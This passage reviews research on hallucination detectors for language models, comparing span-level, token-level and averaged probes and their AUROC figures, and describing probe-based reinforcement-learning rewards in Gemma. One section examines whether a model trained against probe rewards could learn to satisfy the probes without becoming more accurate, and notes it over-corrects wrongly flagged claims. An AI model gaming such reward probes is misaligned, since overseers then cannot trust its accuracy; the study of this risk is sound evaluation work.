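Shelmanov and colleagues also trained the same kind of head on different signals and tested each on held-out biographies. Hidden states alone gave 0.582, attention and probabilities combined gave 0.642, and all three together gave 0.589. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while heads that used attention sometimes hadn't overfitted after ten.

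The head with all three signals received everything the best head did and could in principle have ignored the rest, so its lower score must come from how it learned and doesn't show that hidden states contain less information about truth. The comparison suggests that a larger trained detector on hidden states needs more data or stronger restrictions, such as the weight penalty Han and colleagues used.

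### Masking the tokens outside claims

*Gaokerena* (Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues, 2026) applies uncertainty heads to two Persian medical language models. According to the abstract, the heads rely on hidden states alone, but the inputs listed in the paper are attention weights to the three preceding tokens and the four highest output probabilities.

One paper describes a label map that copies each claim's label to its tokens and masks all other tokens with the code −100. The masked tokens are headings, punctuation and other text that no claim covers, and they make up 39% of all tokens for one model and 45% for the other.

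The map has no stated rule for a token that belongs to both a true and a false claim. The heads that Ghassabi and colleagues report avoid this problem because they pool each claim's tokens and make one prediction per claim. Masking single tokens matters little for these heads, since the loss already covers only claims. Ghassabi and colleagues also don't compare training with and without masking, so the effect of masking can't be determined from their results.

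An earlier filter may matter more. To remove headings, the program discards every sentence shorter than 40 characters before it extracts claims. That would also discard a sentence such as "The drug can cause kidney failure." (34 characters in English), so the head would never be trained or tested on that claim.

The heads reached AUROCs of 0.785 and 0.781 with labels from another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At the default threshold, the first head caught 58% of the false claims, and 45% of the claims it flagged were false. The tests contain 1,951 and 1,687 claims, but each covers only 50 answers, so the results are less certain than one would expect from that many claims.

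### Learning where the spans are

Uncertainty heads need another model to extract the claims first. SpanUQ, the detector described in *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), finds the spans and scores them in one step. It reads hidden states averaged over three nearby layers, which are layers 22, 24 and 26 of 40 for Qwen3-14B.

Zhang and colleagues define a span as a continuous stretch of text that conveys one unit of meaning. Spans can overlap. The span for the claim about Marenholt's birth year could be just "1964", or everything from "She" to "1964", which includes the correct birthplace.

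The detector's design is based on DETR, a model that finds objects in images. It has 32 learned vectors, called queries, each of which can detect a different span. For each query, it predicts a start, an end, the probability that the span is real, and an uncertainty between 0 and 1. Two queries can cover the same tokens, so the detector can handle overlapping spans.

#### Weighting tokens within a span

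Each query also has its own weights for the tokens in its span. Leaving out the soft edges that the method uses, the weight of token t is:

weight(t) = exp(s(t)) / sum of exp(s) over the span

Here s(t) measures how well the token matches the query. In the eight-token span from "She" to "1964", suppose s(t) is 3 for "64" and 0 for the other seven tokens. Then "64" gets 74% of the weight, compared with 12.5% in a plain average. Another query that covers "She was born in Bergen" can weight the shared tokens differently.

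A basic version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.907 without pooled content from the span. Adding a weighted average of that content raised the AUROC to 0.920, while adding a plain average lowered it to 0.897. Uncertainty heads also use a plain average, but only after a transformer has processed the tokens with the claim marked, so the useful information may already have spread across the claim's tokens.

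#### How well it finds spans

SpanUQ's F1 for finding spans is 0.910, but the test is lenient about boundaries. A predicted span counts as correct if its overlap with the real one is at least 30% of the text the two cover together. If the real span is the two-token year, a six-token prediction that contains it would pass, with an overlap of 33%.

Gupta and Buscaldi used "beginning, inside, outside" tags, which allow one tag per token and so can't represent overlapping spans. A detector based on these tags reached an F1 of only 0.079 on the same data. Overlap probably isn't the only reason for the low score, since the detector predicted 165,000 spans when there were about 30,000.

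### Labels that measure agreement

SpanUQ's labels measure whether a model agrees with itself. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues had the model write one main answer and 20 further answers. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the claims in the main answer and judged whether each further answer supported, contradicted or didn't mention them. The label is:

u = contradicting answers / (supporting + contradicting answers)

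If 12 further biographies gave 1964 as Marenholt's birth year, 4 gave another year and 4 gave none, u would be 4/16, or 0.25. For AUROC, a span counts as uncertain when u is at least 0.5, so 1964 would count as certain even though it is wrong. This label can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats because it has learned a false fact.

Five people who hadn't worked on the paper checked 2,000 spans against outside sources and agreed with the labels on 89.4% of them. But most spans were true, and agreement was lower on the false ones. Of the 291 spans with u of at least 0.5, people judged 77.7% false, compared with 8.6% of the other 1,709. About 226 errors therefore had a high label and 147 had a low one, so even a detector that predicted the labels perfectly would miss about 39% of the errors.

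A test against the human verdicts is therefore more informative. Of every 1,000 spans, 186 were false. Discarding the 200 that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain removed 102 of these errors, so SpanUQ caught just over half of the errors, and about half of the spans it flagged were false. A small neural network given the correct span boundaries removed 84, and token entropy removed 64. Discarding 200 spans at random would remove 37.

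### One score copied to every span

Zhang and colleagues compared SpanUQ with detectors that produce one score per response, which they copied to every span. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, using the agreement labels. HaloScope is a classifier on hidden states averaged over the whole response, and SelfCheckGPT measures how consistent the response is with ten further answers. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

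| Method | Unit scored | AUROC over spans | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | Span | 0.939 | 0.685 |
| Neural probe, correct boundaries supplied | Span | 0.881 | 0.575 |
| HaloScope | Response | 0.834 | 0.501 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Response | 0.808 | 0.471 |
| HaMI | Response | 0.775 | 0.445 |
| Token entropy, averaged in the span | Span | 0.603 | 0.097 |

HaloScope copies the same score to neighbouring spans, so it can't rank a false span above a true one next to it. A single score taken at a full stop has the same limitation. HaloScope still reaches 0.834, far above token entropy, which scores each span separately.

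This is possible because nearly all the pairs that AUROC compares come from different responses. If w is the share of false–true pairs that come from the same response, then:

AUROC = w · (AUROC within responses) + (1 − w) · (AUROC between responses)

With 2,000 test responses of equal length and equal error rates, w is 1/2,000. Copied scores always tie within a response, so the within-response part is 0.5. Raising it to a perfect 1.0 would add only 0.00025 to the total.

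Giving every claim in a response the same score works well for comparing claims between responses whenever errors cluster. Suppose every response makes ten claims, with one false claim in half of the responses and six in the other half, and a detector can distinguish only these two kinds of response. One response of each kind gives 7 false and 13 true claims, or 91 pairs of a false and a true claim. The false claim scores higher in 54 pairs, ties in 33 and scores lower in 4, so the AUROC is 0.77, counting each tie as half.

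SpanUQ's higher AUROC therefore also comes almost entirely from pairs of spans in different responses. Scoring each span helps with these pairs because it can rank an isolated error in a good response above a correct statement in a bad one. The same reasoning applies to the results for uncertainty heads, including those in *Gaokerena*, because they also combine claims from many answers.

#### How fair the comparison is

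The difference between SpanUQ and the response-level detectors isn't due only to the unit they score. HaloScope reads the last layer, where Zhang and colleagues found a weaker signal than in the layers SpanUQ uses. HaMI was trained on 5,000 responses, compared with about 17,500 for SpanUQ. Niu and colleagues designed HaMI to score every token, so a test could have used the highest score in each span instead of copying one score to every span.

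The neural probe is a better comparison because it scores the spans directly, and SpanUQ's lead over it is 0.058. This lead may be overstated, because the main results come from a single training run for each of five models, and each run's AUROC is 0.005 to 0.024 higher than that model's average over five runs. For Qwen3-14B, the average is 0.930.

The other detail is how the test pairs predicted spans with labelled ones. During training, the pairing depends on both a prediction's position and how close its uncertainty is to the label. If the test uses the same rule, a prediction that overlaps two labelled spans can be paired with the one whose label is closer to its predicted uncertainty, which would raise the AUROC. The neural probe has the correct boundaries, so this would not raise its score.

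Zhang and colleagues report one result that tests the ranking within responses. When given a clearly certain and a clearly uncertain span from the same response, SpanUQ ranked 94% of the pairs correctly, whereas copied scores would tie. The paper doesn't give this figure for the neural probe, so it is unclear how much SpanUQ's more complicated design helps it find the error in a response.

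## Averaging over a whole answer

Labeling individual claims is expensive, and many collections have only one verdict per answer. A detector trained on these verdicts has to produce a single score for each answer. It can read one hidden state, at the end of the prompt or near the end of the answer, or average the hidden states over the answer. The score can be used to rank whole answers, but copying it to every claim doesn't show which claim is wrong.

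### An observer that averages over the response

The detector in *Grounding Probes* checks whether supplied documents support a response. An observer model reads the documents, the question and the finished response in one pass, without generating text. The detector averages the observer's hidden states at one layer over the response's tokens, and a logistic regression probe scores the average. The observers were Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The responses came from RAGTruth and were written by six other models.

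The researchers chose a reading position by cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, trying seven layers in the upper half of each observer. The table gives each position's AUROC at its best layer.

| Reading position | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Second-last token of the response | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
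| Last token of the prompt | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

Averaging scored higher in all 28 combinations of layer and observer, by at least 0.070. The best layers were just past the middle of each model, and averaging in the final layer instead lowered the score by 0.054 to 0.078.

The comparison with the second-last token slightly favours averaging, since that token is often the last word before the full stop. When Niu and colleagues tested single positions on short answers, the last token scored 0.012 to 0.026 higher than the second-last in all four comparisons. A gain of that size would reduce averaging's lead of 0.10 to 0.12 here, but not eliminate it.

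### Why the end of the prompt is near chance

Because attention is causal, the state at the last prompt token depends only on the documents and the question. RAGTruth pairs each prompt with responses from all six models, so a probe at that position gives the six responses the same score, and the AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. The score also can't reflect which model wrote the response, even though 9.3% of GPT-4's test responses contain an unsupported span, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's.

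Orgad and colleagues' probes at the end of the question scored much higher than 0.52, but they read the activations of the model that then wrote the answer.

Even so, 0.52 is surprisingly low, and the ties between responses to the same prompt don't fully explain it. RAGTruth's test set has equal numbers of responses from three tasks (answering questions, summarizing, and turning data records into text), and the share of false responses ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% between them. The observer's state at the end of the prompt should easily reveal the task, and a probe that detected only the task would reach an AUROC of about 0.73 on the test set. Perhaps the 5,000 responses came mostly from one task, or the probe failed to pick up an easy signal.

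### What an average picks up besides errors

The averaging probes trained on all 15,090 responses reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on the test set. Some of this performance comes from differences between writers and tasks. An average over a whole response should reflect its style and subject well, and identifying only which model wrote the response would give an AUROC of about 0.72.

The researchers measured part of this effect for their best observer. Its AUROC fell from 0.894 to an average of 0.857 when they calculated it separately for each writing model, and to 0.859 when they did so for each task. Holding both fixed at once might lower it further. Response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe's AUROC fell just to 0.881 when they compared only responses of similar length. Most of the signal therefore remained after these checks. Leaving one writing model out of the training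 data changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.02.

The position comparison did not include such checks. Averaging may have beaten the second-last token partly because an average shows who wrote the answer more clearly than a single state near the end does.

How the researchers limited overfitting mattered about as much as where the probe read. A probe on the 14B observer's full 5,120-number average scored 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.801 on the test set. Compressing the average to 512 numbers before training the probe raised the test score to 0.894, and a well-chosen penalty on the weights worked slightly better.

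Other comparisons of reading positions may depend on the probe in the same way, since an early position can look poor because the probe there is weak. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, used ordinary logistic regression on the second-last token of answers from three sizes of Qwen3. On mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.821 for the smallest model to 0.704 for the largest, which looks like overfitting, although the larger model's mistakes may also be harder to detect. They then inserted a few learned vectors into the model's input and trained them together with the probe. This version read activations before the answer began, yet it beat the ordinary probe at the second-last token in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

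### Averaging over calculations

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested averaging on a model's own hidden states. Three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters answered numerical questions about company filings, taken from FinQA and TAT-QA. They reasoned step by step for up to 400 tokens and ended with a number, which a program compared with the correct one. FinQA questions need several steps of calculation, while TAT-QA questions are shorter and more often ask for a figure in a table.

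The probes read activations from a layer two thirds of the way up the model, either at the last prompt token or averaged over the generated answer. The table gives their AUROC.

| Questions | Model | Last prompt token | Average over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.723 | 0.786 |
| FinQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.764 |
| FinQA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.720 | 0.776 |
| TAT-QA | Qwen3-8B | 0.653 | 0.732 |
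| TAT-QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.648 | 0.751 |
| TAT-QA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.660 | 0.733 |

Averaging over the whole answer raises the score by 0.06 to 0.10, and reading at the last prompt token scores well above the 0.52 that observers reached. Here the same model reads the prompt and writes the answer, and each question has only one answer, so the ties in RAGTruth don't occur.

These scores should be compared with a baseline above 0.5. In a pilot on FinQA, Wang trained the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B, and the probe still reached 0.625. Even an untrained network's states differ from token to token, so their average reflects which words and numbers an answer contains, and some of those are associated with harder questions.

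Wang was most interested in confident answers, which he defined as those for which eight further samples all gave the same number. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of these answers were wrong. The averaging probe scored 0.766 on them for Qwen, 0.701 for Llama and 0.755 for Gemma, while the prompt-end probe scored 0.727, 0.699 and 0.715, so averaging had almost no advantage for Llama. Both probes did much better than the best single score based on the model's outputs, which reached 0.55 to 0.62. Much of what the probe detects in confident mistakes is therefore present before the model starts its answer.

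Wang compared the average only with the prompt's end, so his results don't show that it is better than a well-chosen token within the answer. The final number could be such a token, since it is easy to locate and the exact answer tokens did best in Orgad and colleagues' tests. But averaging may suit calculations unusually well. Once a model subtracts where it should divide, every later step builds on the mistake, so many states could carry some trace of it. Consistent with this, the probe's lead over output-based scores was largest for wrong operations and wrong signs, and smaller when the model had picked the wrong figure from the filing.

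#### Moving to other questions

Training the probe on one of Wang's datasets and testing it on the other lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe usually did worse than output-based scores that needed no training. Both datasets consist of numerical questions about company reports, so a probe trained on them may well fail on a biography.

A probe that reads a single token can transfer just as poorly. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of three datasets (trivia, mathematics and medical questions) and tested them on the third, where they scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Transfer in *Grounding Probes* varied with the kind of text. Without retraining, the averaging probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on questions from another collection, HaluEval, but 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries.

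### A test that the last token won

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, got the opposite result on texts that the probed models hadn't written. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. For truthfulness, they used questions from TruthfulQA, each followed by a reference answer labeled true or false. For sentiment, they used the first 120 words of positive and negative Yelp reviews.

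Their probe is a direction w in the space of hidden states, calculated from the difference between the average states of the two classes and adjusted for the spread within each class. The score of a state h is w·h. The table shows the AUROC at the last token and how much it changes with pooling over the answer or review.

| Concept | Model | Last token | Change with maximum | Change with average |
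|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The large losses with the maximum are weak evidence about maximum pooling in general, because Sadeghi and Becker calculated the direction from last-token states and then applied it to every token. At other positions, the classes can have quite different averages and spreads. Suppose the direction scores the last token 3 in a true answer and −3 in a false one, but scores a name in the middle 5 in both. The last token separates the two answers, but the maximum is 5 for both. Sadeghi and Becker describe this as a failure to transfer between positions,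 and they didn't fit a direction on all tokens.

Taking the maximum score causes another problem for truthfulness. They labeled true answers 1, so the maximum comes from the token that looks most true. A false answer with one wrong word can still contain many tokens that look true, and finding the wrong word would require the minimum score. Taking the maximum over a span works in Obeso and colleagues' detector because a high score there means false.

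The comparison with the average is fairer, since Sadeghi and Becker recalculated the direction from averaged states. The average did slightly worse on truthfulness, and the difference was significant in two of the three models. It did slightly better on sentiment, but not significantly. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm on sentiment because sentiment is spread over a whole review. The TruthfulQA answers are also short reference texts with one label each, so the last token has little to summarise.

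### When an average hides an error

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and a probe gives a score of 0.9 to one false token and 0.1 to each of the other 99. The average score is 0.108, compared with 0.100 if every token scored 0.1. Averaging the hidden states and scoring the result once, as in *Grounding Probes* and Wang's experiments, would give 0.104. The maximum token score would rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

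A rise of 0.008 is easier to detect when the averages of true answers vary less. As a simple model, suppose token scores in true answers are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and we ignore the limits of 0 and 1. In one kind of false answer, every token scores 0.05 higher on average. In another, a single token at an unknown place scores 0.8 higher. The table shows the approximate AUROC for telling each kind from true answers.

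| False answer | One token at a fixed place | Average of 100 | Maximum of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token slightly higher | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| One token much higher | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Averaging turns a weak signal in every token into a nearly perfect one because the random variation cancels out. It also beats reading a fixed position when the error could be anywhere, though taking the maximum does far better. Real token scores are less independent, and if they rose and fell together in groups of ten, the average's results would drop to 0.87 in the first case and 0.57 in the second.

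A real error may fall between these two cases, since later states can draw on the false token. The results by task in *Grounding Probes* are consistent with this. On summaries, the averaging probe scored 0.838, while a separate detector that scores each token and keeps the highest score got 0.746. On text written from data records, where an error may be a single wrong value, the token detector did slightly better, with 0.897 against the probe's 0.880. Combining the two scores raised the overall AUROC from 0.894 to 0.924, so each method caught some errors that the other ranked too low.

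Averaging over shorter stretches also limits dilution. In a ten-token stretch, the same false token would raise the average from 0.10 to 0.18. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, pools hidden states within each reasoning step and cites dilution by neutral tokens as a reason to consider using the maximum.

### Learning which tokens to use

HaMI, Niu and colleagues' multiple-instance detector, learns which tokens matter from labels on whole answers. In the 100-token example, it would average the eleven highest scores, which gives 0.173 instead of 0.108. In their own example, the highest-scoring tokens were at or near the exact answer, although the detector never received that answer's location.

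Attention pooling, one method in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), applies a linear probe to a weighted average of all the states. The weights come from learned ratings, much as SpanUQ weights the tokens in a span. If the false token's rating were 5 and the others' were 0, that token would get 60% of the weight and the answer would score about 0.61. Training may not produce such ratings, however.

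HaMI transferred well between four sets of short factual questions. Training it on one set and testing it on another lowered its AUROC by at most 0.045. That is less than Wang's loss, but all four sets used the same kind of prompt and the same labeling method.

Fujikawa and Sato reran HaMI with new answers and labels, and its token selection looked less useful. Without the scaling by agreement between sampled answers, HaMI beat a last-token probe in only six of twelve combinations of model and question set. A detector that averaged learned features of every token beat it in eleven. The scaling helped on most of these questions, but generating and comparing the extra answers limited the detector to fewer than 0.3 answers per second, while the averaging and maximum detectors processed thousands.

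Pooling had a clearer advantage on long answers. Fujikawa and Sato had three models answer LongFact prompts with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens and gave each answer a single label. The table shows the AUROC at each limit.

| Detector | Llama 8B | Mistral 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.648 / 0.748 | 0.619 / 0.669 | 0.655 / 0.720 |
| HaMI without scaling | 0.683 / 0.818 | 0.672 / 0.716 | 0.730 / 0.783 |
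| Average of learned features | 0.768 / 0.851 | 0.669 / 0.728 | 0.753 / 0.742 |
| Maximum of learned features | 0.781 / 0.861 | 0.750 / 0.849 | 0.781 / 0.788 |

Every pooling method beat the last token at both lengths. Scaling by agreement changed HaMI's results here by less than 0.01, perhaps because two long answers rarely agree or disagree as a whole.

The labels make it hard to say whether these detectors find isolated errors. GPT-5 mini judged each long answer from its own knowledge. At the longer limit, it labeled only 35 of the 70B model's training answers false, out of at most 1,000. If an answer made 40 independent claims and each had a 95% chance of being true, 87% of answers would contain at least one error. GPT-5 mini probably missed many small errors or disregarded them. If so, an answer labeled true may contain several false claims, and detecting them would not improve a detector's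 score.

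## Finding the claims while the text is being written

Most of the AUROCs reported for long answers cover only spans that an annotator has already marked. Obeso and colleagues, for example, test their probe on entities that Claude has already listed, so the probe only has to rank them. A new answer comes with no such list, so the detector also has to identify which tokens make up a claim. If it is meant to intervene during writing, it has to do this before the rest of the text exists.

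### Errors that don't show up on marked spans

A probe that runs over a whole answer can wrongly flag background tokens. Suppose an answer has 15 false entities, 50 true ones and 700 background tokens, and a probe flags 9 of the false entities, 5 of the true ones and 7 of the background tokens. Of the 14 flags on entities, 9 are right (64%), but a reader sees all 21 flags, of which only 9 are right (43%). The AUROC over entities does not depend on how the probe scores background tokens.

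The detector can also misplace a span's boundaries. In the sentence about Elsa Marenholt, a span that contains only "19" omits "64", the incorrect part of the year. A span that runs from "Bergen" to "64" combines a true place with a false year, so the two receive a single verdict.

A detector never scores the spans it misses. If it finds 90% of the false spans and correctly classifies 70% of those, it catches 63% of all false spans, whereas a test on spans that were already marked would give a rate of 70%.

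### How long each reading position has to wait

The delay depends on word order as well as reading position. The table compares the original sentence, "She was born in Bergen in 1964 and studied under Karl Lindqvist.", with "In 1964, Marenholt was born in Bergen." It counts tokens from "64", where the error appears, and treats "Marenholt" as three tokens, as before.

| Reading position | "She was born in Bergen in 1964 and…" | "In 1964, Marenholt was born…" |
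|---|---|---|
| First token of the year | 1 token before the error | 1 token before the error |
| Last token of the year | No delay | No delay |
| End of the birth-year claim | No delay | 6 tokens later, at "born" |
| End of the sentence | 7 tokens later | 9 tokens later |

In the second sentence, the entity ends well before the claim does. The state at "64" is the same whether the sentence continues "Marenholt was born in Bergen", which is false, or "Marenholt's family moved to Oslo", which may be true. A probe that reads only the year can estimate the risk of an error, but it can't check a claim that the model hasn't made yet. Waiting for "born" would solve this, but it would require a way to recognise that the claim is complete.

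A detector that pools over a complete entity usually has to wait until the next token shows whether the entity has ended, since "New York" may still become "New York City". A detector that keeps the highest score can flag an entity before it ends, but later low scores can't remove the flag.

Rewriting a claim takes even longer because another model has to extract it first. An average over the whole answer is available only when the answer is finished.

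### A detector that finds its own spans

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used one probe to find the entities and another to judge them, both on Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 48 layers.

The labels come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model. Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 LongFact++ prompts. Gemini extracted every checkable detail or assertion (an "entity"), then used web search to label each one as supported, not supported or undecided. It did this twice, and if the two verdicts differed, the entity counted as undecided. Of the roughly 5 million labelled entities, 65% were supported, 23% not supported and 12% undecided. Obeso and colleagues count both unsupported and undecided entities as false, while Prasad and colleagues count only the unsupported ones.

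The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer that reads the states from layer 20. At each token, it predicts whether that token and the one before it belong to the same entity. In the original sentence about Marenholt, the positive labels would fall on "64", "Lind" and "qvist". This separates adjacent entities, which an inside-or-outside label would merge. Taken literally, though, the rule gives a one-token entity such as "Bergen" no positive label, so another rule would be needed to find it.

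The classification probe then reads every token of the entity at layers 20 and 30, so a five-token entity gives ten hidden states. Each of its 16 heads computes its own weighted average of a learned transformation of these states. As in SpanUQ, each state gets a score, and a softmax over the entity turns the scores into weights. The score is q·k/√128, where k is a second learned transformation of the state and q is a learned vector. A final layer turns the 16 outputs into one probability that the entity is false.

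#### From 0.94 to 56% of the errors

The classification probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini had marked. In the full test, the localization probe supplied the spans, and the detector flagged every entity that scored above 0.7. The flags triggered corrections that went straight into the text. In this test, 85% of the flags were right, and the detector caught 56% of the false entities.

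The strict threshold, rather than the localization probe, could explain nearly all of the low recall. The detector raised about 0.9 false alarms per answer, and each answer contained about 50 entities that weren't false, so it wrongly flagged roughly 2% of them. If the scores of true and false entities followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch about 54% of the false ones at that false-positive rate. Obeso and colleagues' recall of 59% to 72% was measured at a false-positive rate of 10%, so it isn't evidence of a better detector.

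The way Prasad and colleagues match flags to errors may also hide some boundary mistakes. A flag matches a false entity if it contains the whole entity and the two overlap by more than half of either one's length, so an overlong flag can count as correct. If the flag covers only part of the entity, a language model decides whether they match.

When a flag matches no known error, Gemini checks the claim on the web again, and the flag counts as correct if Gemini now rejects the claim. Errors the detector missed aren't rechecked, so the procedure can raise precision but not recall. Running the classification probe on Gemini's spans at the same threshold would show how much worse the detector performs because it has to find the spans itself.

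### From probe scores to rewards

Prasad and colleagues used the detector to train Gemma by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The falsehood score only selects which entities to work on. The rewards come from two further probes:

1. The detector flags an entity in one of Gemma's answers.
2. In a separate prompt, Gemma chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation, such as "actually, let me check that", followed by a correction. It makes 32 attempts per entity.
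3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each attempt. One probe on its hidden states estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error, and another does the same for retractions.
4. The frozen copy also judges in words whether the attempt is readable, specific and consistent with the chosen action.
5. Training favours the attempts whose reward is above the average for that entity.

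Gemini had graded the examples for the two reward probes, again using web search. Only 14.7% of the original model's corrections fixed the error, but 69.4% of its retractions withdrew the right claim.

A correction that passes the checks earns its probe's score, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. An unreadable attempt earns −0.2, and one that is vague or keeps the claim earns 0. Because retracting is easier than correcting, a retraction earns less:

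reward = 0.65 × (probe score − λ), with the part in brackets limited to 0.1–0.95

If both probes give 0.80 and λ is 0.10, the correction earns 0.80 and the retraction earns 0.455. The value of λ rises when more than 40% of valid attempts are retractions and falls when fewer are, which keeps the model from retracting everything.

This adjustment seems to have been necessary. Over the first 60 training steps, the share of correctly flagged errors that the model properly retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share it fixed fell from 4% to under 3% and increased only later.

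Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing these rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Having Gemini check every attempt would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees.

### How much the false claims fell

The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but the trained model doesn't achieve this alone. The table gives averages over three test runs. The last column also counts successful repairs, and it counts a new error whenever the model wrongly withdraws or changes a true claim.

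| Set-up | Entities per answer | False entities per answer | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.6 | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 63.4 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model, with its corrections inserted | 61.3 | 13.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, with the best of 32 corrections inserted | 59.1 | 9.6 | 58% |

Running the detector and inserting the original model's own corrections therefore achieves more than half of the reduction without training. In the full system, 35 of the 58 percentage points come from fewer errors in the text written after a correction. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a model becomes more careful after reading its own corrections.

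Repairs add another 13 points. An average answer contains 9.6 false entities. The detector catches 5.4 of them, and the model fixes or properly retracts 3.1 of those. The 0.9 false alarms per answer offset part of this gain, leaving about 7.4 errors. A retracted claim counts as resolved even though the false statement stays in the text, followed by the retraction.

Training made the detector's false alarms more harmful, because the trained model almost never keeps a true claim that the detector has wrongly flagged. The original model kept between 29% and 44% of such claims. The rewards encourage the model to change flagged claims, since keeping one earns nothing and a readable, specific correction earns at least 0.1.

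An early mistake can also spoil the rest of an answer. Asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly said it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. About 3% of answers with inserted corrections went wrong this way.

### Did the model only learn to satisfy the probes?

A model trained against a probe could learn to produce hidden states that score well without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues prevent the model from doing this directly by computing the rewards from the hidden states of the frozen copy, which training can't change. But the model could still learn to write text that scores well on the probes without being more accurate.

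The best evidence against this comes from Gemini's web checks. When the model made a single attempt per error, the share of correctly flagged errors that it resolved rose from 17% to 52%. Much of the increase came from retractions, which are weak evidence because a model that retracts every flagged claim will do well if most flags are right. The rise in the share of errors it fixed, from 4% to 17%, is more convincing because a fix has to supply the correct fact.

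Other tests checked for side effects. As the table shows, the trained model didn't reduce its errors by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed about the same; the largest drop was 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

These results share a weakness because Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the outcome. If Gemini tends to reject true but obscure claims, the probes can learn to do the same and the trained model can benefit from it, and none of the tests would reveal the problem. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not report a rate of agreement. Verdicts from people, or from an unrelated checker, would make the 58% figure much more reliable.

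The probes were at least a better guide than the model's own ratings. When the original Gemma made 256 attempts at resolving each error, using the probes to choose among them resolved 34% of the correctly flagged errors, while using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on such ratings made the model write more false claims.

### Scoring every token, with no spans at all

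A detector can also avoid the search for spans by assessing every token separately, including background tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* does this for mathematical solutions with a detector called TokenHD. TokenHD is a fully fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, rather than a probe on a frozen model. It reads a finished solution, usually one that another model wrote.

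Four language models produce the training labels by copying out the fragments of each solution that they classify as wrong. Only 64% of these fragments match the solution word for word, and a restoration step raises this to 98%. Each model marks a solution several times. In each attempt, every token that overlaps a fragment gets a 1, and the token's final label is a weighted average across attempts and models. For example, with two models weighted 0.7 and 0.3, a token that the first marks in three of four attempts and the second marks in one of four gets the label 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. The weights come from a small set of solutions with reference labels.

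GPT-5 and o3, two stronger models, label the test solutions. For wrong solutions, the paper reports an F1 score over tokens, which combines precision and recall. Correct solutions have no false tokens, so for these the paper reports the share of tokens the detector leaves unflagged.

| Problems | 0.6B: F1, wrong solutions | 0.6B: unflagged, correct solutions | 8B: F1, wrong solutions | 8B: unflagged, correct solutions |
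|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.64 | 94.8% | 0.65 | 98.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.61 | 90.1% | 0.64 | 98.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.64 | 89.3% | 0.69 | 95.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.65 | 93.2% | 0.68 | 97.6% |

The larger detector is only slightly better at locating errors but raises far fewer false alarms. On a correct 400-token solution from MATH-500, the smaller one would flag about 21 tokens and the larger one about 5.

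The main results don't separate precision from recall on wrong solutions. An F1 of 0.65 could mean 65% for both, or 50% precision with 93% recall, and a reader would notice the difference. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement about where errors begin and end, since GPT-5 and o3 each score only 0.79 to 0.88 against their own combined labels.

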